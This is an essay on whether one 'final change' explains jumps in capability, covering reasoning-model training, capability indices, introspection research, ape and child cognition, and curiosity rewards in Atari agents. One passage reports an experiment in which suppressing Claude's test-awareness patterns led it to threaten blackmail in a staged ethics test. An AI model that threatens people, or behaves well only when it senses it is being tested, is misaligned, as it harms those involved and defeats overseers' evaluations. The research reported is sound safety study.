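The same training can work much better on one model than on another. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two small models of similar size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. At around step 30 of 250, Qwen began to write longer and more accurate responses, and it finished at about 60 percent correct, compared with about 30 percent for Llama.

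Gandhi and colleagues traced the difference to what the models did before the training. They counted four habits: checking results, abandoning a failing approach, setting smaller goals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen already did all four more often than Llama. A Llama model more than twenty times as large did better than the small one but still rarely abandoned a failing approach. Base models therefore already monitor their work, to a degree that varies with their size and family. The initial amount matters because reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already sometimes does, as DeepSeek's formula implies.

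To test this explanation, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that displayed the habits, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before. The primed Llama matched or overtook Qwen. It did equally well when the worked examples ended in wrong answers, so it must have learned the habits rather than the solutions. Examples without any reasoning left Llama at 30 to 35 percent, as did examples filled with meaningless placeholder text of the same length, so writing more was not enough by itself. Llama also caught up with Qwen after extra training on mathematical web pages that the researchers had selected and reworked to bring out the habits.

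This result fits the idea of a missing gear better than any of the evidence from animals does. Llama already had enough arithmetic skill to double its final score, and a short lesson in checking and backtracking let later reinforcement learning bring it out. Reinforcement learning without the lesson helped Llama much less.

However, the habits came in degrees. Qwen had them in partial form, the larger Llama had some of them, and a model can learn them from ordinary mathematical writing. The experiment also covers only two small models and one game. The habits are hard to count, because late in training Qwen stopped writing out its checks and tried one solution after another until one worked.

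### The size of the jump

Scores on a mathematics contest do not show how much general ability improved. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, because, it says, the best models usually reach the top of any one test within one to three years. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

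On Epoch AI's figures, o1-preview scored 135.2 in September 2024, 5.2 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AI Impacts' method converts this gain into years of progress at the earlier rate. Scores had risen about 3.3 points a year from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that rate, a gain of 5.2 points would have taken 1.6 years. It took 0.2 years, so the discontinuity was about 1.4 years.

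That baseline is probably too low. GPT-4 was about 7 points ahead of GPT-3.5, released a year earlier, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 begins just after a large advance. Epoch AI estimates about 8 points a year for the whole period before April 2024, though it warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. With a baseline of 8 points a year, the discontinuity shrinks to 0.4 years.

Two other models complicate the calculation. OpenAI's o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model released on the same day as o1-preview, scored slightly higher, at 136.4. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 132.3, and Epoch's table dates it to May 2024, before Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table below shows the discontinuity in years for each choice of models.

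| Earlier record | Earlier rate (points a year) | Jump to o1-preview | Jump to o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The Gemini rows may understate the jump. Google's smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, gained 7.5 points between its May and September versions, and Epoch lists only one score for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so that score may partly reflect a later version. The best estimates of the jump therefore range from about half a year to a year and a half of progress, far short of even a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard.

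Even these estimates are more precise than the data allow. Epoch's range for o1-preview is 129.7 to 139.7, and the lower end is below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. The spacing of the scale is also partly a convention. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. With a different spacing, the same test results would give a different number of years.

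The jump looks far larger on a narrower measure. In DeepSeek's comparison, o1-mini scored 63.6 percent on the AIME, while GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier, scored 9.3 percent. On short factual questions, o1-mini did much worse than GPT-4o, scoring 7.0 percent against 38.2. Averaging over many tests hides both differences.

### A jump or a faster trend

The record kept rising quickly after o1-preview. OpenAI's full o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0 in November 2025. If growth had returned to 8 points a year after o1-preview scored 135.2 in September 2024, the record would have been about 145 by November 2025. Faster growth therefore added about 9 points in those 14 months, whereas o1-preview was only about 3 points above the old trend. Most of the benefit came as developers improved on the first reasoning models, which looks more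 like a cascade than a missing gear, since a missing gear would have given most of its benefit at once.

For *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, two straight lines described progress best overall, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the data do not establish that there was a jump.

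The fourth measure, the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not trained them for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so an acceleration would be hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a program can easily check answers. Reinforcement learning works best on such problems, and progress elsewhere may have been slower.

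It is also unclear how much of the acceleration came from self-monitoring. Epoch dates the faster growth of its index to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. Over the same months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning, and had models write out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning also changed the training goal from predicting text to getting the right answer, so this period was not a test of reflection alone.

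Extra computing power can help without any self-monitoring. For example, a model can answer the same question many times and submit its most common answer, which requires no judgement about which answer is right. DeepSeek raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9 to 86.7 percent this way, and Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote over nine answers raised an early ChatGPT model's score on school arithmetic from 76.7 to 88.2 percent. However, the placeholder text in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment gave Llama just as much room to write and did not help. Extra computing power and the habits that make use of it both seem to matter, and an overall index cannot separate their effects.

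### Longer tasks

If self-monitoring improves, systems should be able to finish longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. A system's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. According to a summary by Globaia, the longest horizon grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR regards measurements above 16 hours as less reliable. This is about a 30,000-fold increase, or fifteen doublings in seven years.

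If each step of a task takes a person about the same time, the rate of uncaught errors must have fallen by a similar factor. Systems may have caught more of their errors or made fewer, and the horizon does not show which.

Horizons had been growing for five years before the first reasoning models, so the training that produced those models cannot explain all of the increase. Epoch AI finds that growth became about 40 percent faster in October 2024, a month after o1-preview. A speed-up of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of seven months to five. Horizons grew faster but did not jump, so there is no sudden step for a final part to explain.

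### Networks that predict themselves

A reasoning model that rereads its own text is monitoring its work, but it need not represent its own internal states. Other researchers have given machines an explicit self-model and measured the effects. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small neural networks to classify handwritten digits, photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict part of their own internal activity. Training reduced the total

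*w*₁ × (classification error) + *w*₂ × (average squared error in predicting its own activity)

where the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ set the importance of each task. A network can reduce the second error by predicting its activity better, or by making the activity simpler and so easier to predict. The networks did become simpler. On two measures of complexity, those with a self-model scored lower than those without, and in most cases the effect grew as *w*₂ increased.

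In this experiment, adding a self-model made the networks simpler but not much better at their main task. Accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly on digits and photographs, and rose slightly on film reviews. When *w*₂ was very high, the smallest networks failed to learn the digits properly.

Premakumar and colleagues suggest that the main advantage may be social, because a system that can easily predict itself should also be easy for others to predict. They did not test this, but they cite earlier work in which an artificial agent with a model of its own attention improved modestly when working alone and greatly when it had to cooperate. That pattern would fit an account of human evolution in which self-modelling mattered mainly because it helped people work together.

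Robots provide clearer evidence of a practical benefit. A robot with a model of its own body can try out movements in simulation, which is easier than trying them physically. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared this approach with learning directly from experience in robots with different numbers of independent movements. The self-model's advantage grew with the number of movements, which accounted for 90 percent of the variation in that advantage. A self-model of this kind would therefore help little in a simple body and a great deal in a complicated one, which partly meets the readiness condition for a jump. But if machines became more complicated steadily, the benefit would also grow steadily. The self-model also represents only a body, and predicting how an arm will move does not help a system judge its own reasoning.

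### What a model can report about itself

A language model can reach the right answer and still give a false account of how it did so. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention a finding from Anthropic that a model's explanation of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They compare this to people, who also often invent explanations for their own behaviour.

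Researchers disagree about whether language models have any real access to their internal states. *Looking Inward* (2024), by Binder and colleagues, argues that models can learn about themselves by introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) disagrees in the case of linguistic knowledge. It notes that models have needed special training to show strong signs of introspection. It also identifies a weakness in a common kind of test, which checks whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model's. Two models that learned from different text may differ for many reasons besides introspection, and those differences alone could produce that result.

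Jack Lindsey of Anthropic avoided this problem by changing a model's internal state directly. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), he added the pattern of activity for a concept, such as "all caps", to a model's activity, then asked whether it noticed an injected thought. On other trials he injected nothing. Some models could sometimes tell the two kinds of trial apart and name the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded more often than some other models, and it reported some injections immediately, before writing anything from which it could have inferred them. Lindsey cautions that when a model adds details, for example that the thought seemed too intense, it may be making them up.

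Later work has not settled how much such a model knows. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites a paper by Fornasiere and colleagues, who report that models recognise random noise in their internal activity. It also cites Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, who describe emergent introspection as "content-agnostic". If they are right, a model may detect that something is unusual without having access to what it is.

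Even a crude alarm could be useful, as it is to a monkey that can decline a test. But injected concepts are different from errors, so a model could be good at noticing injections and no better at catching its own mistakes. These tests are therefore evidence of limited self-knowledge, not of greater ability.

### A workspace inside a language model

The strongest link between internal organisation and ability comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers looked for concepts the model is ready to talk about. For each word in its vocabulary, they found the pattern of internal activity that on average makes the model more likely to use that word, immediately or later. Only a few dozen of these patterns are active at a time, and they make up less than a tenth of the model's internal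 activity.

The model both talks about these patterns and reasons with them. When it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" appears, though the word is in neither the question nor the answer. If the researchers replace that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answers 6 instead of 8. Swapping the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changes its answers about the capital, the language, the continent and the currency. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small amount of information becomes available to many specialised systems at once.

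They then removed the ten most active patterns at each point in the text, across a range of the model's layers. In the heaviest version, accuracy on questions requiring two steps of silent reasoning fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The model could still classify the mood of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer directly. Writing can apparently replace part of the workspace, which may help explain why long written working is so useful to reasoning models.

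These results show that the workspace matters for reasoning, but having a workspace is not the same as monitoring oneself. Dehaene and Naccache describe two separate requirements for consciousness: global availability, in which information is open to flexible use, and self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself and reasons with it. They read the study as evidence that the base model has global availability but apparently not self-monitoring. Their commentary grew out of exchanges with Lindsey, who worked on the study, so it is not fully independent.

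Signs of self-monitoring appear after the training that turns Claude's base model into an assistant. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the word "fictional" becoming active when Claude plays a character, as if to mark the character's words as not its own. When Claude fails to keep a forbidden thought out of its workspace, "damn" often becomes active. The paper compares only the base model and the finished one, so it does not show whether these signs appeared suddenly or gradually.

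Removing the whole workspace also reveals little about the value of the self-monitoring in it, because the facts and intermediate results disappear too. As with brain injuries, the loss in performance may be greater than what the missing part contributed. In a narrower experiment, Anthropic's researchers suppressed only the patterns, such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that Claude had recognised a staged test of its ethics. Claude then sometimes threatened blackmail, which it had never done in that test with the patterns intact. Its awareness of being in a test had affected what it chose to do, but the experiment did not measure whether it could solve fewer problems without that awareness.

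## Could a change in motivation have been the final change in humans?

Yudkowsky's second candidate for the final change was motivation. Early humans may have thought about different things than their ancestors did, without thinking any better. An ape that works out how to fix a stone point to a shaft has solved the problem for good, and for everyone who copies it, whereas an ape that outwits a rival will have to do it again tomorrow. In the formula achievement = ability × share, the relevant share is therefore the fraction of time spent on problems whose solutions accumulate. If it rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, useful discovery rises a hundredfold with no change in ability. For an animal awake twelve hours a day, that is an increase from 43 seconds a day to 72 minutes.

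Groups also lose discoveries. Suppose a group makes *D* discoveries in each generation and loses a fraction *L* of everything it knows. Its knowledge grows until gains and losses balance, at

stock of knowledge = *D* / *L*

This stock grows a hundredfold if *D* rises a hundredfold, or if *D* rises tenfold and *L* falls tenfold. Curiosity would mainly raise *D*, and a wish to copy others faithfully would mainly lower *L*. In Lewis and Laland's simulation of culture, the rate of loss mattered far more than the rate of invention, which is evidence for copying over curiosity as the final change.

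### Why the share might have stayed low

If a change of motive could achieve so much, we need to explain why selection did not produce it earlier. Exploring takes time away from feeding, and unfamiliar things can be poisonous or dangerous. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans' curiosity* reports that wild Sumatran orangutans were generally reluctant to touch a strange apparatus that researchers presented to them. Young orangutans were bolder than adults but also more likely to show signs of agitation. Orangutans approached more readily if a companion did. When the forest held more food, they looked at the apparatus more but were less inclined to approach it, so interest and boldness do not always increase together.

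An explorer may also bear the whole loss from exploring and get little of the benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discovery brings a group of 50 an extra 100 meals, shared equally, and that the finder loses five meals by exploring instead of foraging. The finder receives two meals and is three worse off. But selection also depends on benefits to relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. The other 49 members receive 98 meals, which outweighs the finder's loss if their average relatedness to the finder is above about 3 percent. For first cousins, it is 12.5 percent. Sharing would therefore discourage curiosity in large, mixed groups but not in small family groups.

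If nobody copies the finder, the finder keeps the whole benefit, but the discovery is lost when the finder dies. Selection then favours only as much exploration as brings a net benefit within one lifetime. Christiano points out that selection would not favour more exploration for the sake of later technology.

A wish to copy does not have this problem, because the copier gets the skill. Its difficulty is that there is little worth copying at the start.

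### Curiosity in orangutans

In *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans*, Damerius, Forss and colleagues (2017) tested whether apes with similar brains solve more problems if they are more interested in their surroundings. They studied 103 captive orangutans, 41 in European zoos and 62 in rehabilitation stations in Borneo and Sumatra. The animals belonged to two closely related species, which did equally well.

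One test measured each orangutan's interest in people. A man it had never met stood a metre from its enclosure, side-on for 30 seconds, then turned and tried to make eye contact for another 30. An animal scored low on a scale from 0 to 14 if it retreated, and high if it came close and begged or offered to trade. Other tests measured how soon each animal touched unfamiliar food and an unfamiliar toy.

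In the main test, each orangutan had ten minutes with a box that held honey behind a clear front, with no person present. A stick could reach the honey in a straight channel, but a second channel had a bend that only a rope could get round. The researchers counted four achievements, from pulling out a stick that was already in place to feeding the rope round the bend. The typical orangutan managed one, eleven managed none, and ten solved the rope problem.

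Each extra point an orangutan scored for interest in people raised its odds of success on any one of the four tasks by about a quarter. Orangutans that touched the strange food and toy sooner also did better. Whether an orangutan had grown up with its mother, with human carers or in a station made no detectable difference.

The successful orangutans tried a wider variety of actions on the parts of the box that mattered. This variety accounted for 36 percent of the variation in success, while variety on the other parts accounted for 3 percent. Interest in people accounted for 13 percent of the variation in useful exploration and 5 percent of the variation in success. Since 0.13 × 0.36 is about 0.05, the figures fit Damerius and colleagues' proposal that interest in people leads an orangutan to explore more usefully, which makes it better at solving the problem.

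These findings would also fit other explanations. An orangutan that has had friendly dealings with people has probably handled more ropes and boxes, so it may have known more at the start. Poking a finger into the honey channel is already close to solving the puzzle. Interest in people was not general curiosity, because it did not predict how soon an animal touched new food or toys. Among the 28 animals that also met unfamiliar orangutans, interest in people did not predict interest in those orangutans either.

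How much apes explore seems to differ much more between the wild and captivity than among captive animals. Damerius and colleagues note that captive orangutans are far more interested in new objects than wild ones. *Wild and zoo-housed orangutans differ in how they explore objects* (Laumer, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) also reports differences between the two. Captive apes have regular meals and no predators, so they risk little by exploring. This shows that apes can explore more without any genetic change. Nobody has seen zoo orangutans build up a technology as a result, but zoo groups are small, have existed for few generations, and have keepers who solve most of their problems for them.

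### Wanting to do things together

Michael Tomasello, a developmental psychologist who helped create the earlier test battery for apes and children, thinks humans differ from other apes most in how they join with others. In *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* (2005), he and his colleagues argue that apes understand a good deal about what others see and want, but only humans form shared goals, in which both partners know they are working together. He calls this shared intentionality. It requires the ability to keep both partners' roles in mind and a wish to share experiences with others.

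Babies show this wish by around their first birthday, when they point at things just to get someone else to look, whereas apes that point usually want to be given something. When an adult suddenly stopped playing a game with them, toddlers tried to bring the adult back in, but young chimpanzees raised by people did not.

A motive of this kind could affect both *D* and *L*, since partners would spend more time on shared problems and bother to teach each other. It would also fit the results of the test battery.

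*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a critical review, disputes the theory using evidence on mind reading, helpfulness, imitation and cumulative culture. Some of the awkward evidence comes from Tomasello's own group, which found that young chimpanzees will hand a person an object that is out of reach. Wild chimpanzees also hunt monkeys together, and some field researchers report that the hunters take different roles. Tomasello replies that each hunter may just be choosing the best position for itself, given where the others are. It is hard to tell which explanation is right by watching the hunts, because both predict much the same movements.

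Even if Tomasello's theory is right, it does not make the final change purely a matter of motivation. An ape might fail to share goals because it does not want to or because it cannot represent them, and the theory includes both explanations. According to the review, the theory's most convincing claim is that apes do not copy actions they can see are pointless.

### Copying more than necessary

The evidence for that claim began with Horner and Whiten (2005), *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*. They showed a puzzle box to 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a sanctuary in Uganda and to 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. A demonstrator pushed a tool into a hole in the top of the box, then opened a door at the front and used the tool to pull out a reward. The first action did nothing, because a barrier inside the box stopped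 the tool. The box came in an opaque version and a clear one that made the barrier visible.

The table gives the median percentage of tool insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59 | 6 |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8 | 0 |
| Children, opaque box first | 71 | 80 |
| Children, clear box first | 80 | 75 |

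The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless action once they could see that it was useless. In separate tests, they usually chose a rake that would touch the food over one that would not, and avoided a rake that a clear barrier blocked. The children kept copying, even though the experimenter had told them to do whatever they thought necessary and had left the room, so she was not there for them to please. However, children in a pilot study had said they thought the game was about copying.

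This looks like a difference in what the two species want to do. If chimpanzees copied the whole sequence when they could not see inside the box, they were able to copy it, and with the clear box they chose not to. But chimpanzees poke sticks into holes anyway, so they may have learned only where to poke. In *Push or pull*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello showed apes of all four great ape species a door that someone either pushed or pulled open. Most of the apes opened it, but the method they had seen did not affect the method they used. Horner and Whiten did find some copying of method. Chimpanzees that had seen the demonstrator lift the front door lifted it 96 percent of the time, while those that had seen her slide it lifted it 33 percent of the time.

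Other researchers have since found this "over-imitation" in children and adults across different cultures, while chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop the steps they recognise as irrelevant, according to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*. It also occurs outside the laboratory. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that 84 of 100 people who did not know they were in an experiment copied at least some useless actions after watching a demonstration. Only 18 of 121 people who saw no demonstration performed any of these actions.

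Children might copy useless steps because they think the steps work, which would be a reasoning error rather than a motive. Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects, which made this error less likely. Copying increased with age, and the older children copied more from a live demonstrator than from a video, which suggests a social motive. Yet they also copied more when the demonstrator did not make eye contact, which a simple wish to please would not explain. Marin, Richert and Fong (2026), in *Methodological concerns restrict generalizations about children's overimitation*, warn that methods vary so much between studies that some reported effects may come from details of procedure.

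Copying without asking why could preserve techniques like the preparation of nardoo. Suppose a recipe has three essential steps that look pointless. A learner who keeps each step half the time keeps all three one time in eight, while a learner who keeps each step 98 percent of the time keeps all three 94 percent of the time. With 1.1 learners for each teacher, as in the earlier example, the average number who learn the recipe correctly from each teacher rises from 0.14 to 1.04, which is enough for the recipe to spread. Both learners could be equally capable of carrying out the steps.

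Of the three motives, this one has the clearest route from a slight change to a large effect, but the puzzle box may exaggerate the difference between the species. Preparing a poisonous plant is more like using the opaque box than the clear one, because nobody can see the poison leave. Chimpanzees that were given the opaque box first were not far behind the children on it, at 59 percent against 71 percent. The gap was largest on the clear box, where copying wasted effort. A human advantage would have mattered most in cases between these two, where a learner wrongly thinks it can see how something works.

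### Differences among people

People also differ in curiosity, so we can study how much it matters within our own species. *The hungry mind* (von Stumm, Hell and Chamorro-Premuzic, 2011) combined earlier studies of students' marks and concluded that curiosity was a "third pillar" of academic performance, alongside intelligence and conscientiousness. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Intellectual Curiosity Predicts Academic Success, Study Finds* put the number of studies at 200. However, only four of the correlations were between curiosity and marks, and *Do Investment Traits Intellectual Curiosity and Confidence Predict Academic Performance?* (Powell, 2017) found that two of those four came from the same students.

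Powell recalculated the result with a corrected correlation, and then with need for cognition, a closely related but more studied measure of how much people enjoy effortful thinking. Each weight below is the rise in marks, in standard deviations, when one trait rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

| Measure of curiosity | Correlation with marks | Weight of intelligence | Weight of conscientiousness | Weight of curiosity |
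|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Original, corrected | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Need for cognition | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

A student far above average in curiosity (by two standard deviations) but otherwise average would do better than about 66 students in 100 with the original weight, and 56 with the lowest. Monteath (2019), in *Cleverness, contentiousness, creativity and curiosity*, drew on 63 studies and found that need for cognition did not significantly predict marks once other traits were accounted for. Powell advised on the project, so this support is not fully independent.

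None of these effects is close to a hundredfold. But schools are a poor place to look for an effect that large, because they make every pupil study the same subjects, which keeps the share of time spent on each nearly fixed. Marks also reward learning what others have already discovered. Among adults, the share of time varies enormously. Someone who works on mathematics for thirty years may prove several theorems, while a more talented person who never works on it proves none.

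Paying people to try harder on an intelligence test changes their motivation without changing their ability, at least for an hour. Angela Duckworth and colleagues (2011), in *Role of Test Motivation in Intelligence Testing*, combined experiments of this kind and found that rewards raised scores by about 10 IQ points on average. Timothy Bates and Gilles Gignac (2022), in *Effort impacts IQ test scores in a minor way*, ran three new experiments with 1,201 adults and estimated an effect about a quarter as large, though it was not statistically significant in any single experiment.

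Even the higher estimate is weak evidence about a large change in motivation, because people taking a test already give it most of their attention, and that share can't rise much.

### Curious minds become more able

The hundredfold figure assumes that ability stays fixed, but an animal that explores more also learns more. Suppose a mind starts with an ability of 10 and gains one point for every 100 hours it spends on technical problems. At a share of 0.1 percent, it spends about 88 hours on them in 20 years, and its ability reaches 10.9. At 10 percent, it spends 8,760 hours on them and reaches 97.6. The second mind is then about nine times as able as the first, and its rate of discovery is about 900 times as high, instead of 100. Real learning would slow down over time, so the true figures would be lower. But a psychologist who tested the two minds as adults would find a large difference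 in ability and might well conclude they had been born with different brains.

Early experience affects how well apes think. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes adult chimpanzees that had spent their first two years in poor conditions. They did worse than mother-raised chimpanzees on a test of flexible learning, although both groups had lived in the same place for the six years before the test.

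*Investment and intellect* (2013) reports an average correlation of 0.30 between measures of curiosity and similar traits and adult knowledge and intellect. This could be because curious people become more able or because able people enjoy learning more. Monteath describes the extreme form of the first view, put forward by the psychologist K. J. Hayes in 1962, that all differences in intelligence come from differences in the drive to learn. Powell studied 152 psychology students for signs that curious people become more able. Once he took their reasoning ability into account, curiosity did not help to predict how much psychology they knew, though his test of knowledge was unreliable.

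This objection makes the final change harder to identify, but the idea of a motivational change still makes sense. If a mutation made infants more interested in people, and 20 years of attention to people then made them better at reasoning, the mutation still acted on motivation. The objection also helps the hypothesis, because it explains how a slight change of interest in infancy could produce a large difference in adult ability. It also means that tests of adults cannot distinguish between the two candidates.

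### How to tell motive from ability

The most direct way to test whether apes do worse than children only because they do not care is to reward success with food. Food seems to remove the difference on physical problems, where apes matched two-year-old children, but it did not on social ones. A chimpanzee that fails to use a pointing finger to find hidden food loses something it presumably wants. Either it lacks an ability, or it lacked an interest in people during the years when children were using theirs to develop that ability.

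Measuring how much apes and children learn from each hour of attention to a task would help distinguish these two explanations. If the difference between the species began with motivation, both should learn similar amounts per hour, and children should pull ahead because they put in more hours. If it began with ability, children should learn more per hour. Researchers would have to start in infancy, before practice had changed what either could do.

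The range of skills that improved is also evidence about which kind of change occurred. Better reasoning should help with everything a creature does, including finding food and dealing with rivals. A change of interest should help only with the things the creature now pays attention to, and might make it worse at whatever it now neglects.

Raising apes among people from birth is the closest thing to an experiment on the motive itself. Damerius and colleagues report that apes raised this way do better than others on physical and social problems, and think that interest in people may explain much of the difference. Yet none of these apes has learned to talk or taken up human culture as a child does. If they had fully acquired a child's interest in people, this would be strong evidence that motivation was not enough. But the chimpanzees that let the adult stop playing in the toddlers' game had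 also grown up with people, which suggests that apes raised this way do not fully acquire that interest.

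## What happens when AI systems are given curiosity or new aims?

Raising an ape among people does not reliably give it a child's interest in them, but a programmer can make a machine seek out new things by adding one term to its reward. Researchers have done this many times with reinforcement learning agents, often testing them on Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari video game.

### A game with few rewards

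The player explores a temple whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. To leave the first room, it must climb ladders, dodge a creature, pick up a key and go back to open one of two doors. Even a perfect player takes hundreds of steps between rewards. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the room once every few million. Learning algorithms that did well on many other Atari games scored close to zero on this one.

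Long sequences are hard to complete by chance because the probabilities of completing each stage multiply. Suppose a reward lies at the end of ten stages, and random play completes each stage one time in ten. The agent will need about ten billion attempts to reach the reward once, and until then it gets no sign that any stage was worth completing. If each stage earned a small reward, the agent could master the first and then start on the second. It would need about ten tries per stage, or 100 in all, plus the practice needed to make each stage reliable. Rewarding novelty can supply these small rewards, because completing a stage usually takes the agent somewhere new.

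Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, added a bonus of this kind to the points from the game:

bonus = 0.05 / √(*N* + 0.01)

Here *N* is the number of times the agent has seen the current screen. The agent earns 0.5 for a new screen, 0.05 for one it has seen once, and 0.005 for one it has seen 100 times.

A simple count does not work, because exactly the same screen rarely appears twice. Bellemare and colleagues instead estimated *N* from a model that gives every possible screen a probability. If the probability of a screen is ρ before the model learns from it and ρ′ afterwards, then

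*N* = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose a screen starts with a probability of 0.0100. If seeing it raises the probability to 0.0198, *N* is about 1. If the probability rises only to 0.0101, *N* is about 99, because seeing a screen again changes its probability less when it is already familiar. A new screen that resembles old ones counts as partly familiar.

After 50 million frames of play, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and the agent without it had visited two. After 100 million frames, or about 19 days of continuous play, the agent with the bonus averaged 3,439 points, more than any earlier agent.

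How much the bonus helped depended on how well the agent could learn from what it found. Bellemare and colleagues had also changed how their agent learned from delayed rewards. Without that change, the agent still explored far more with the bonus, but its performance soon collapsed. When they gave a similar bonus to a different algorithm, A3C, it averaged 1,127 points after 200 million frames, and only 143 if it treated each lost life as the end of the game.

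### Rewarding surprise

Burda and colleagues replaced the count with a measure of surprise. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen into an arbitrary list of numbers that is always the same for that screen. The second is trained to reproduce those lists for the screens the agent has seen. The bonus is the second network's squared error, which is large for unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar.

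An agent given a simpler bonus, for failing to predict what the game will do next, can get stuck watching anything random, such as static on a television. Burda and colleagues saw this happen. The game sometimes repeated an action at random, so an agent stepping near a doorway could not predict which room it would end up in. An agent with the simpler bonus went back and forth between two rooms and averaged only 400 points.

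The table gives average scores on six games in which rewards are hard to find.

| Game | No bonus | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

By 2018, ordinary agents could score about 2,500 points on Montezuma's Revenge without a special exploration method. The bonus therefore tripled the score, a much smaller effect than comparison with earlier agents suggests. It made little or no difference on three of the six games.

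Burda and colleagues also trained agents on the bonus alone, with no reward for points. These agents still found more than half of the rooms, and in the best setting four out of five runs reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The agents collected points because picking up keys and opening doors led to new rooms.

Seeking novelty did little to help the agent plan far ahead. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the last room lies behind two of the doors. To reach it, the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut, but opening those doors brings an immediate reward. The agent rarely saved the keys, and only by accident. Once it had collected the rewards it could get reliably, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they were hard to reach.

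### Where curiosity helped less

Bellemare and colleagues ran A3C with and without their bonus on 60 Atari games. The bonus reduced the number of games on which A3C failed to do much better than random play from 15 to ten. It greatly raised scores on some games, such as Kangaroo (from 47 to 5,476), and greatly lowered them on others, such as Up and Down (from 34,363 to 8,706). In a comparison that included DQN, an older algorithm, plain A3C had the best score on 26 games and A3C with the bonus on 24. DQN scored 4,170 on Kangaroo without a bonus, so a lack of curiosity was not the only reason plain A3C did badly on that game.

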